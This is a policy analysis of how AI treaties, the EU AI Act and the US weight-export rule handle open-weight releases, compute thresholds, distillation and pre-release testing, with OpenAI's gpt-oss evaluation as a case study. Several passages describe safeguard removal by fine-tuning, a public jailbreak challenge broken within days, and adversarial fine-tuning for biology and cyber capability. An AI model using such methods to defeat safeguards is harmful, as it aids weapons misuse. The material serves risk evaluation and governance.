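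In the appendices, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States work with China on standards for open weights and for testing, both related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as one of the steps governments could take today. Appendix C sketches a hypothetical path to the treaty, starting with joint declarations and research on verification. In Stage Two, the two governments would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, leaving out weights and algorithms, and notify each other before major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds.

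In the voluntary stage before the treaty, governments would have to announce an open release beforehand if they counted it as a deployment, but they would not need permission. The treaty, which arrives in Stage Four, does not require them to announce deployments. MIRI's shorter account of the path mentions only notice of training runs. Unless the parties kept the earlier arrangement, a rival would get less warning of a release under the binding treaty than in the voluntary stage.

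### The draft applied to each class of model

| Class of model | What the draft controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy model above the cap | Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Use of published models; publication of closed ones |
| Model trained legally below the cap | Approval and testing, if the run exceeds 10²² FLOP | Publication, whatever the tests find |
| Model above the cap with an authorised exception | Permission for the run and oversight of it | Publication of the result |
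| Model from a non-party | The non-party's supply of chips; members' post-training of the model above 10²³ FLOP | Downloading, hosting and using the model |

The gap is easiest to close for authorised exceptions, because nothing in the draft prevents the technical body from writing a ban on publication into the permit. For other runs above 10²² FLOP, the body could already demand the finished model and test it, so a power to refuse publication would be a small addition. Such a rule would not cover models below that level. Scher and colleagues think models of this size have so far been harmless, but distillation from a strong legacy model could change that.

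Closed legacy models would need a new clause. Article XIII covers only models from declared runs, so the technical body could not test a legacy model unless its owner trained it further and declared the run. The world's strongest models would therefore be exempt from testing as well as free to release.

A model from a non-party is subject to the post-training limit once it reaches a member state, because the definition covers any training after pre-training, wherever the pre-training took place. The draft does not forbid running the model. Its commentary suggests that members could go further and bar non-parties from using members' models through online services, though such a ban would have little effect on a model whose weights were public.

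### Higher caps in other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four concern verification and do not specify a threshold. The others are the MIRI draft, the "pause button" proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The caps below come from Koopmanschap and Barten's list, and the last column compares them with published estimates of training compute.

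| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Licensing or monitoring from (FLOP) | Size of model still lawful to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | Less than a third of DeepSeek-V3's compute |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None listed | DeepSeek-V3, R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | GPT-5 and well beyond |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | GPT-5 and well beyond |

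A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is about fifteen times Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute. Under such a cap, a developer could lawfully train a model much larger than GPT-5 and, if there were no release rule, publish it. This cap is a thousand times higher than the MIRI cap, a difference equal to a little over six years of progress in training efficiency if efficiency triples each year.

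Two of the proposals also limit how fast a computer may run, which makes *A Narrow Path* stricter than its headline figure. It bans machines above 10¹⁹ operations per second, the rated speed of about 10,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. If that limit applies to the whole system used for a run, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than three years. A 100-day run could use at most 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still more than the estimate for GPT-5. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher and would allow a 10²⁷ FLOP run in under four months.

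The level of the cap affects which models a release rule needs to cover. Under the MIRI cap, new models would at first be weaker than the best existing ones, so the rule would mostly need to cover old models that are still closed. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, developers could go on training stronger models for years, and the treaty would need a way to review each new one before publication. Licensing from 10²⁵ FLOP upwards would let an authority review the largest models, but it would miss several leading open models of late 2025 and early 2026, which took only about half that much compute.

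According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, however much compute they take. This suits open models better than a fixed limit on post-training because it would cover low-compute distillation. But inspectors can barely detect such a run and would have even more trouble establishing what it did to the model, so the rule would mainly bind developers who already intend to comply.

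Supporters of a high cap can argue that governments are more likely to sign a treaty that interferes less with their companies. This is plausible, but the conflict would then shift to publication. A government that accepts a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP because its companies can keep working may be unwilling to stop them from releasing the resulting models.

### Relaxing or leaving the treaty

The MIRI draft has no end date. Under Article XV, a state may leave with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, wording that Scher and colleagues take from earlier arms-control treaties. During that year, it must help the other parties certify that it will be unable to develop, train, post-train or deploy dangerous systems, including systems above the treaty's thresholds. It must also hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, but the article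 does not mention model weights.

No one could honestly issue that certificate if it covers published legacy models. DeepSeek-V3 is above the training threshold and fits in the memory of sixteen H100s, and a departing state may keep clusters of that size. The parties could at most certify that the state could not run such a model for large numbers of users. For a closed model, they could ask that every copy be deleted, but they would have trouble confirming it.

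Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how a compute treaty might end. Eight existing arrangements, covering subjects from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, have rules for states that want to leave, but none sets conditions for deciding that the whole treaty has served its purpose. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw earlier with four months' notice.

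Finke bases the four months on how quickly a rival outside the treaty could build a large data centre. The fastest so far took about that long. Published weights would also shorten the warning. Finke assumes that members cannot switch off each other's chips, so a state might leave with its data centres intact. If a strong base model were public, that state could skip the largest training run and start with post-training. A thousand H100s could do 10²³ FLOP of post-training within a few days. The danger of a departure would then depend heavily on the best model published by that date.

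Relaxing the cap creates a similar problem. Finke envisages gradual increases. Suppose the parties raised the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, then lowered it again two years later after an accident. Inspectors could enforce the old limit on the same chips, but they could do nothing about models that developers had published in the meantime, which would become a new generation of legacy models. This is a good reason to decide on training and publication separately, and to permit publication later than training.

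The evidence that justifies more training may also be of little use in deciding whether to publish a model. Finke discusses resistance to misuse as one possible condition, measured by paying testers to try to make a system produce harmful output. In one trial, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Even a perfect result would show only that users could not defeat the safeguards of a closed service. Anyone with the weights could remove those safeguards by further training.

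One drawback of delaying publication is that the benefits of each higher cap would go first to the few companies allowed to train at that scale and to their customers. A delay would also be hard to justify if the parties had raised the cap because of better vaccines or more secure software, since these defences work against users of open and closed models alike. The case for a delay is strongest where a model's safety depends on its developer's continued control.

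A release rule could outlast the cap if the parties put it in a separate agreement. Finke describes a limited precedent in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which keeps a withdrawing state bound until the end of any armed conflict it is fighting. A state could still ignore such an obligation and publish after withdrawing, but the other parties would have a legal basis for responding.

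Under the MIRI draft, if China or the United States released a powerful legacy model while still a member, the other could ask for an explanation under Article XI but could not point to a violation. It could propose an amendment, which its rival could veto. If it regarded the release as a grave threat, the only step it could take alone under the treaty would be to give notice of withdrawal.

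## The EU AI Act and the US weight-export rule: two thresholds for published models

The European Union and the United States have both written laws that tie open weights to a compute threshold, which the MIRI draft does not do. The EU's AI Act gives developers of large published models extra duties but lets them publish. The US AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 restricted exports of the largest closed models and exempted published ones. The US government never enforced the rule, so its effects can only be inferred from its text.

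### Duties for large open models in the EU

The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Article 51 presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, meaning roughly that it could cause serious harm across the EU. The developer can try to rebut this presumption. The Commission can also give a model below this threshold the same status if it judges the model equally capable.

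Below 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer that publishes a model under an open-source licence is exempt from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the licence must let people use, change and share the model without commercial restrictions, and the developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use or collects personal data from users for anything but security.

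A model that poses a systemic risk does not qualify for the exemption. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protecting the weights against theft becomes pointless once the developer publishes them. The other duties still make sense for an open model, and a developer that fulfils them may publish a model of any size.

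Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would not remove the copies of an open model that users already hold. The prospect of a fine matters more, because it can make a developer careful before release.

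A treaty could borrow the Act's timetable for notification. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP, which may be well before training ends. The Act does not require the Commission's approval for publication, but a treaty's verification body could use the time after notification to prepare a pre-release review.

The threshold misses many of the open models that matter most. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 and several later open models each took only about half of 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the Act does not presume that they pose a systemic risk. Özcan and colleagues warn that the Act could create a two-tier system, with rigorous scrutiny of closed models and little oversight of similarly capable open ones. If open developers keep reaching a given level of capability with less compute, a FLOP threshold will tend to create such a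 system even though it applies equally to open and closed models.

### Modified copies of a published model

In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on who is responsible for a modified model. Its *General FAQ* explains that a person who modifies a model becomes its provider, with a provider's legal duties, only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. Those duties normally cover just the modification. However, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, anyone who exceeds that threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* reports that if the original compute is unknown, the threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and one-third of 10²³ FLOP for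 any other.

These thresholds are very high compared with the compute used in the work on R1. One-third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about six times what DeepSeek used to turn V3-Base into R1. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's samples took at most 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and even the lower fallback threshold is 13 times that. The Commission seems to have intended the thresholds to be this high. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach one-third.

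*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that the most dangerous modifications, those that remove safeguards, take almost no compute. It cites an experiment in which ten training examples were enough to compromise a model's safety training. The objection is correct, but the guidelines mainly address who must document a new model, and it would be unreasonable to impose a provider's duties on every company that adapts an open model to its own business.

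A treaty that copied the one-third rule would have a further problem, because the allowance grows with the compute used to train the original model. Someone starting from a published model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could add 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, ten times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, before any duty applied. A fixed limit on post-training, like the one in the MIRI draft, is at least no looser for stronger published models.

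### What the US rule controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports within the US Commerce Department, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration. The framework set new limits on chip exports and created a category of controlled technology, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations and explains that the Bureau considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

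The *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws, required exporters to have a licence to send these weights to any country. An exception covered companies based in the United States and 18 other places, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, under certain conditions. The Bureau would normally refuse a licence for companies based elsewhere. The rule also covered weights produced outside the United States in data centres that used controlled chips. Foreign customers could still use the models over the internet.

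Publishing a model's weights needed no licence. The Bureau wrote that exempting open-weight models was consistent with its general practice. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives the legal reason, which is that published technology falls outside US export regulations altogether. Free-speech law would also complicate any attempt to require a licence for publication. A company with a closed model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have needed permission to send the weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to publish them for everyone, including the Chinese military.

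A company that improved an open model and kept the result closed would rarely have needed a licence either. According to ArentFox Schiff, the rule covered such a model only if the additional training exceeded both 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model. DeepSeek's work on R1 took less than a hundredth of the lower of those two limits.

The government had not formally repealed the rule by the summer of 2026, although AGORA labels it defunct. In May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, decided that this announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concludes that the Diffusion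 rule remains legally in effect. The eCFR, an official online edition of federal regulations, still named the 4E091 category in its section *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* on 7 August 2026.

The Trump administration has since taken a different approach, but it also began by exempting open models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* in August that officials had previewed a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. The framework did not cover open-weight models, though the officials said they were considering extending it to them.

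### How one release loosens the rule for everyone

A note in the rule exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train a model that matched the most advanced published one on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. The effective threshold was therefore 10²⁶ operations or that amount of compute, whichever was higher.

Suppose three American companies have closed models trained with 2, 3 and 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and all three need export licences. Then a developer in another country publishes a model that would take 4 × 10²⁶ operations to match. The licensing threshold rises to that figure, and the companies with the two smaller models can export them without a licence, although neither company has published anything and no authority has found their models safe. If someone later published a strong enough model, the third company could do the same. Since nobody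 can recall published weights, the threshold would not fall again unless the Bureau rewrote the rule or more efficient training reduced the compute needed to match the published model.

A threshold that rises as models are published makes sense for export control, because a government gains little by stopping its companies from selling abroad what foreign buyers can download for free. It makes much less sense for a treaty meant to hold every member below a certain level, because a single model published by a non-party would raise the limit for all of them. A government that wanted a looser limit could encourage a developer outside the treaty to publish one.

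Refusing to raise the threshold would also have drawbacks. Members' developers would have to withhold models no stronger than one that everybody already had, and they would reasonably question the purpose. The parties could instead leave the training cap where it was and let members publish models up to the level already public, once the verification body had confirmed that level with its own tests. The release threshold would then rise only to the level set by the outside release, and nobody could use a release to gain permission for larger training runs.

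The American note shows how hard such a clause is to draft. It refers to the number of operations "needed" to train an equally capable model, but this depends on who does the training. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on a mathematics contest after about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Under a literal reading, the compute needed to match R1 would be no more than that, and R1's release would not have raised the threshold. If "needed" meant the compute that a typical developer would use, the figure could be many times higher. A company in doubt could ask the Bureau for a ruling, but two rival states would have no such authority to ask unless the treaty created one. Public benchmarks add another difficulty, because developers can train towards them, so a published model might raise the threshold further than its real abilities justified.

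### A fixed line and a falling one

A treaty could fix its release threshold in FLOP, as the EU did for the duties in its AI Act. This design is the easiest to administer, because developers would know before training whether they could publish the result, and inspectors could compare the declared compute with chip records. But because training keeps getting more efficient, developers would be allowed to publish slightly more capable models every year.

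Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the Act's 10²⁵ figure, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the Act contains no formula for doing so. The survey cites a proposal to raise the figure to 10²⁶ because the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. A higher figure would keep the duties focused on the few largest models. A treaty meant to hold capability steady would have to lower its threshold instead, because a model does not become less dangerous when bigger ones appear. Its drafters should expect pressure to raise the threshold, as proposed for the EU, since more developers would exceed a fixed one each year.

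The alternative is a line that falls on a schedule. If training efficiency improves by a constant factor each year, the threshold that keeps capability level is:

threshold after *t* years = starting threshold ÷ (yearly factor)ᵗ

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold annual gain in training efficiency. At that rate, after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that once took 9 × 10²⁴, nearly three times the compute of DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI published a higher estimate in 2025, with wide uncertainty, so the treaty's drafters could not treat the threefold figure as settled. The last column below uses a sixfold annual gain, purely as an illustration.

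| Years after the start | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP then matches, at 3× a year | Threshold needed at 3× a year | Threshold needed at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

An error in the factor compounds each year. If the treaty assumed a factor of three and the true factor was six, then after two years it would let a developer publish a model as capable as one trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. After five years, the equivalent would be 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the treaty assumed six and the true factor was three, it would ban many models weaker than those it had once allowed. The verification body could correct the schedule each year by measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed set of test scores.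 Since this already requires testing capability, the body could just as well test the models that developers want to publish.

The falling line also reaches training runs too small for inspectors to monitor. If it falls by a factor of three each year, it drops below 10²² FLOP, where reporting starts under the MIRI draft, after a little over four years. If it falls by a factor of six, this takes about two and a half years. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, tracking new chips and supervising known data centres remain workable as a compute threshold falls, but finding hidden sites becomes intractable because small sites look like ordinary buildings. They cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

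This problem is less severe for a release threshold than for a training cap. An inspector enforcing a cap has to discover secret runs, whereas a developer that publishes a model reveals that it exists, so the verification body only has to find out how much compute it took. For a large run, it can check chip records and electricity use. For a run of 10²¹ FLOP, it may have only the developer's word, so a low threshold would restrain only developers who report their compute honestly.

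### A delay behind the closed models

A treaty could set a waiting period instead of a number of operations, allowing a developer to publish a model once closed models of the same capability had been in use for, say, twelve months. The idea resembles a recommendation by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications. In a 2024 report on open models, which the Bureau cited, NTIA called the abilities of closed models a good indicator of what open ones would later be able to do, and wanted the government to encourage audits of closed models that were ahead of open ones. The Bureau made a related argument for its own rule, saying that if models spread in stages, governments have time to understand each generation and prepare protections.

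Open models are currently about four to seven months behind the frontier, so a twelve-month rule would delay the leading ones by a further five to eight months. Open developers could accept this more easily than a ban, because they could eventually publish every model. The rule would also adjust to progress automatically, without anyone having to estimate training efficiency.

The certainty of eventual release is also the design's main fault. If a cap stopped the best closed models from improving, the treaty would allow developers to publish equally strong models a year later. A year might be long enough to fix software flaws but not to prepare for a biological threat. The parties would need the power to pause the one-year countdown for particular dangers, which would require testing models for those dangers.

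They would also have to agree on when the waiting period starts. Companies and military laboratories may use a model for months before outsiders know about it. If the period started with internal use, a government could reveal a secret model to bring a release forward. If it started when a company put a model on sale, commercial decisions would determine when releases were allowed. It would be harder to manipulate if it started when the verification body first tested a closed model at the relevant level, but the body would then need access to closed models as well as open ones.

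### A line based on tested capability

Özcan and colleagues come closest to proposing a threshold based on tests. They want developers to open a model only when credible evidence shows that its risks can be managed, with more openness for models shown to be safer. Government safety institutes would define the risk thresholds and testing methods. To show why a common standard is necessary, they compare two decisions from May 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published an update of R1 that later scored higher than Opus 4 on an aggregate of general benchmarks. The comparison shows that two companies could treat similarly capable models in opposite ways without breaking any common rule. It does not prove that R1 was equally dangerous, because general benchmarks do not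 measure what Anthropic's undisclosed tests measure.

The main advantage of testing is that it measures the danger itself. More efficient training would not make the threshold less effective, and a large but harmless model, such as one for translation or weather, could still be released. But the tests have to cover what users could do with further training. The rival states would also have to agree on which results were unacceptable, and they may not want to show each other their best tests for weapons-related knowledge. A compute threshold needs far less trust because both sides can do the same calculation.

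### The distillation gap

A FLOP threshold measures the compute used to train the published model, however capable the model that generated its training data. A company can train a large model above the release threshold, keep it closed as the rules require, and use its outputs to train a smaller model below the threshold. It can then publish the smaller model without breaking any rule.

Suppose the release threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and the teacher was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. The student is the size of DeepSeek-V3 and has had 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of ordinary training. Fine-tuning it on the teacher's output, using as much text as DeepSeek used for its R1 distillations, would add about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of its total. The student would stay at a third of the threshold, although it had learned from a model trained with twenty times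 as much compute. If it turned out like the models DeepSeek distilled from R1, it would be weaker than its teacher but much better than what its developer could have achieved without a teacher.

A fixed compute threshold fails in this case. A falling threshold also fails, because distillation gives a sudden gain to anyone with access to a strong teacher model, and a schedule based on average progress would not account for that gain. Drafters could set either threshold low enough to cover the student model, but it would then also cover every ordinary model of the same size.

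Counting more of the compute helps only if the count includes the teacher's own training. The AI Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, already count the compute used to generate synthetic training data. For R1's samples this was at most about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, far too little to matter. If a treaty counted all of the teacher's compute toward the student's total, the example above would reach nearly 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the threshold. But a model can also pick up a stronger model's answers from ordinary web pages, as V3-Base may have done, so the parties would have to limit the rule to deliberate use of a teacher, which is hard to prove. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and that none has an independent technical way to check whether a developer has used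 distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold.

A limit based on tested capability still works despite the gap, because the authority tests the student itself, regardless of where its ability came from. A release delay also works if the treaty compares models by tests rather than by compute. A student that matched last month's best closed model would then have to wait like any other model. Under either rule, the authority would also have to consider what happens after release, since users could train the published student further on answers from closed models still on sale.

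The strongest design is therefore probably to base the decision on tests and use compute only to determine which models a developer must submit. If compute were the sole criterion for submission, the gap would reopen, because the student in the example would never be tested. The treaty would also need to make developers declare any model they deliberately trained on the outputs of a model above the line, however small the new model was. Inspectors could rarely prove that a developer had failed to declare a model. A company that publishes under its own name would at least risk a penalty if an employee or a rival exposed it, but an anonymous group would not.

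## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing a model before its weights are released

A release test has to cover what users could do with a model by training it further. OpenAI tried to measure this for gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model whose weights it published on 5 August 2025. Before publishing, its researchers trained private copies of the model to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and cyberattack, and compared them with models that people could already use. The case is good evidence of what a release test can measure, but only indirect evidence of how rival governments could run one together, because OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and decided to publish.

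According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token, and it runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

### How OpenAI tested a modified model

Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often a model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that refusal rates measure only the version the developer published. The OpenAI team therefore trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and to do better in dangerous subjects. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could improve gpt-oss but could not have built it.

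The team continued the model's reinforcement learning on the system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. For biology, they trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions. They gave it extra practice in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where it was furthest behind human experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

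OpenAI measured the results against the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below High, and three open models: the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

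| Biology test | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge (multiple-choice questions on hands-on know-how) | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (mistakes in published protocols) | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek-R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers about biological threats) | About 20% | Lower | Too close to separate from any of the three |
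| TroubleshootingBench (mistakes in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly above all three |

The modified model beat the expert score on Gryphon Free Response but scored below the experts on both tests of finding mistakes. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. The modified model did about as well as o3 on these on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a web browser.

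The cyber training achieved very little. It raised the model's score on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack unaided. Gpt-oss failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early, and the training did not fix these general weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker working offline might accept that, but on a live system so many failures would probably attract attention.

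OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, concluded in mid-2025 that the modified model did not reach High in either field. Epoch AI has since reported GLM-5.3's success against Firefox, which suggests that the best open models are now much more dangerous for cyberattacks than gpt-oss was.

### What the outside reviewers could judge

OpenAI showed its method to SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Some of these changes improved the tests considerably. For example, an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' ability, so OpenAI corrected it and tested every model again.

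METR made 17 of the recommendations, working from a draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial on a different model (METR, 2025). It could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether to publish the weights. METR also signed a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It removed one reference to an earlier draft but says that its conclusions did not change. OpenAI counts nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, while METR's own table adds up to eight.

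The more important disagreement was about what counts as High. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI answered that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it chose them. METR could therefore assess how OpenAI had trained and tested the model, but not whether the result should count as a pass. Under a treaty, each government would be in METR's position when the other's companies wanted to publish a model's weights, and neither would be likely to accept that position.

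### Why the published version is the wrong one to test

The published version of gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer, but a modified version scored higher than the experts. An authority that tested only the file OpenAI meant to publish would have missed this ability.

In cybersecurity, the same kind of exercise made almost no difference, because the published model never refused OpenAI's cyber tests and had already been trained extensively to use tools. A reviewer therefore can't test the published version and add a standard allowance for later changes, because the right allowance depends on the subject and on how much training the developer has already done. The allowance can be large even for general reasoning, as DeepSeek showed when it turned V3-Base into R1.

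Reviewers have to consider further training because most safeguards that developers add after the main training run do not survive it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that users can consistently undo these safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. It proposes leaving dangerous material out of the training data instead, so that the model never learns it.

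The team, from the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8 per cent of the collection. A less strict version used a small language model to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged during the last stage of training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions related to biological threats. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, and they still did not readily learn it. Earlier safeguards had failed after less than a tenth as much training.

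This is the most encouraging result so far for publishing weights safely, but a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or gives the model a search tool. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped with this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. The questions also tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker needs.

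The fine-tuning was also very small by the standards of a treaty:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The MIRI draft would let anyone use almost 800 times as much compute without reporting it. A state could afford training on that scale, and it is unclear whether filtering would withstand it.

Partial filtering of training data does not seem to work. OpenAI cut certain biology data by about half when it trained gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Filtering would probably be even harder for cyberattack skills, which overlap heavily with ordinary programming. A reviewer should give a developer credit for filtering only after trying to reverse its effects.

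### Submission and testing under a treaty

An international release review could build on Article IV of the MIRI draft, which already lets the Coalition Technical Body obtain the finished model from any training run above 10²² FLOP. The review would also have to require anyone publishing a model, including a legacy model, to submit it first.

The developer should submit the exact file it intends to publish. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version, and their results differ slightly from those in the model card. The modified model is one point ahead of o3 on Tacit Knowledge in the paper, but o3 is ahead in the card. The technical body could record a digital fingerprint of the file it tests, so anyone could later confirm that the developer published the same file.

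The developer should also submit its training records, because outsiders cannot reliably work out the compute from what companies disclose. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, but gives the amount of training data only as "trillions of tokens". At the speed DeepSeek's chips reached when training V3, those chip-hours would amount to about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues put the figure at 5 × 10²⁴. But if OpenAI trained on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V3, the usual formula gives only 4.5 × 10²³, less than half the cap in the MIRI draft. Without the records, outsiders cannot be sure whether the draft would have allowed OpenAI to train the model. The records should also name any stronger model whose outputs the developer used, to cover distillation.

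Testing should take place at the developer's site or in a sealed facility. Article IV forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training facility, and the same rule would suit a release review. The testers would produce a more dangerous version of the model than the developer submitted, and they should delete it afterwards.

The hardest technical step is estimating what users could achieve with further training. The reviewer first has to decide how much compute to assume. At $2 per chip-hour, the lowest budget in OpenAI's threat model would buy 500,000 hours, or about 6 × 10²³ FLOP at the speed of DeepSeek's chips. That is six times the limit on post-training in the MIRI draft. A reviewer who trusted the limit could test with 10²³ FLOP, but using more would be wiser, because a group that hid its chips could exceed the limit and training methods will improve after the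 model is public.

The reviewer also needs people who are good at this work. OpenAI used one of the best training systems in the industry on a model it had built itself, and an international body would start with neither advantage. It could ask the developer to do the training under supervision, but a developer that wants to publish has a reason not to try hard. One safeguard would be to test the method first on an old model whose later improvement is known. If the reviewers started with DeepSeek's V3-Base and fell far short of R1's performance, their estimates for a new model would probably be too low as well.

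### Deciding whether a model may be published

OpenAI applied an absolute standard and a relative one. It asked whether the modified model reached High, and whether the model would add much to what open models could already do in biology.

The relative standard is reasonable for a single release but can fail over many. Suppose a treaty let each new model score up to three points above the best existing open model on a test of dangerous knowledge. After ten releases, open models could have gained 30 points without any developer breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and advise developers to weigh absolute risk too. The set of models available for OpenAI's comparison changed during its tests. SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss was generally better than DeepSeek-R1, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out before OpenAI finished. The company found them competitive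 with the modified gpt-oss, which supported its conclusion that gpt-oss would add little.

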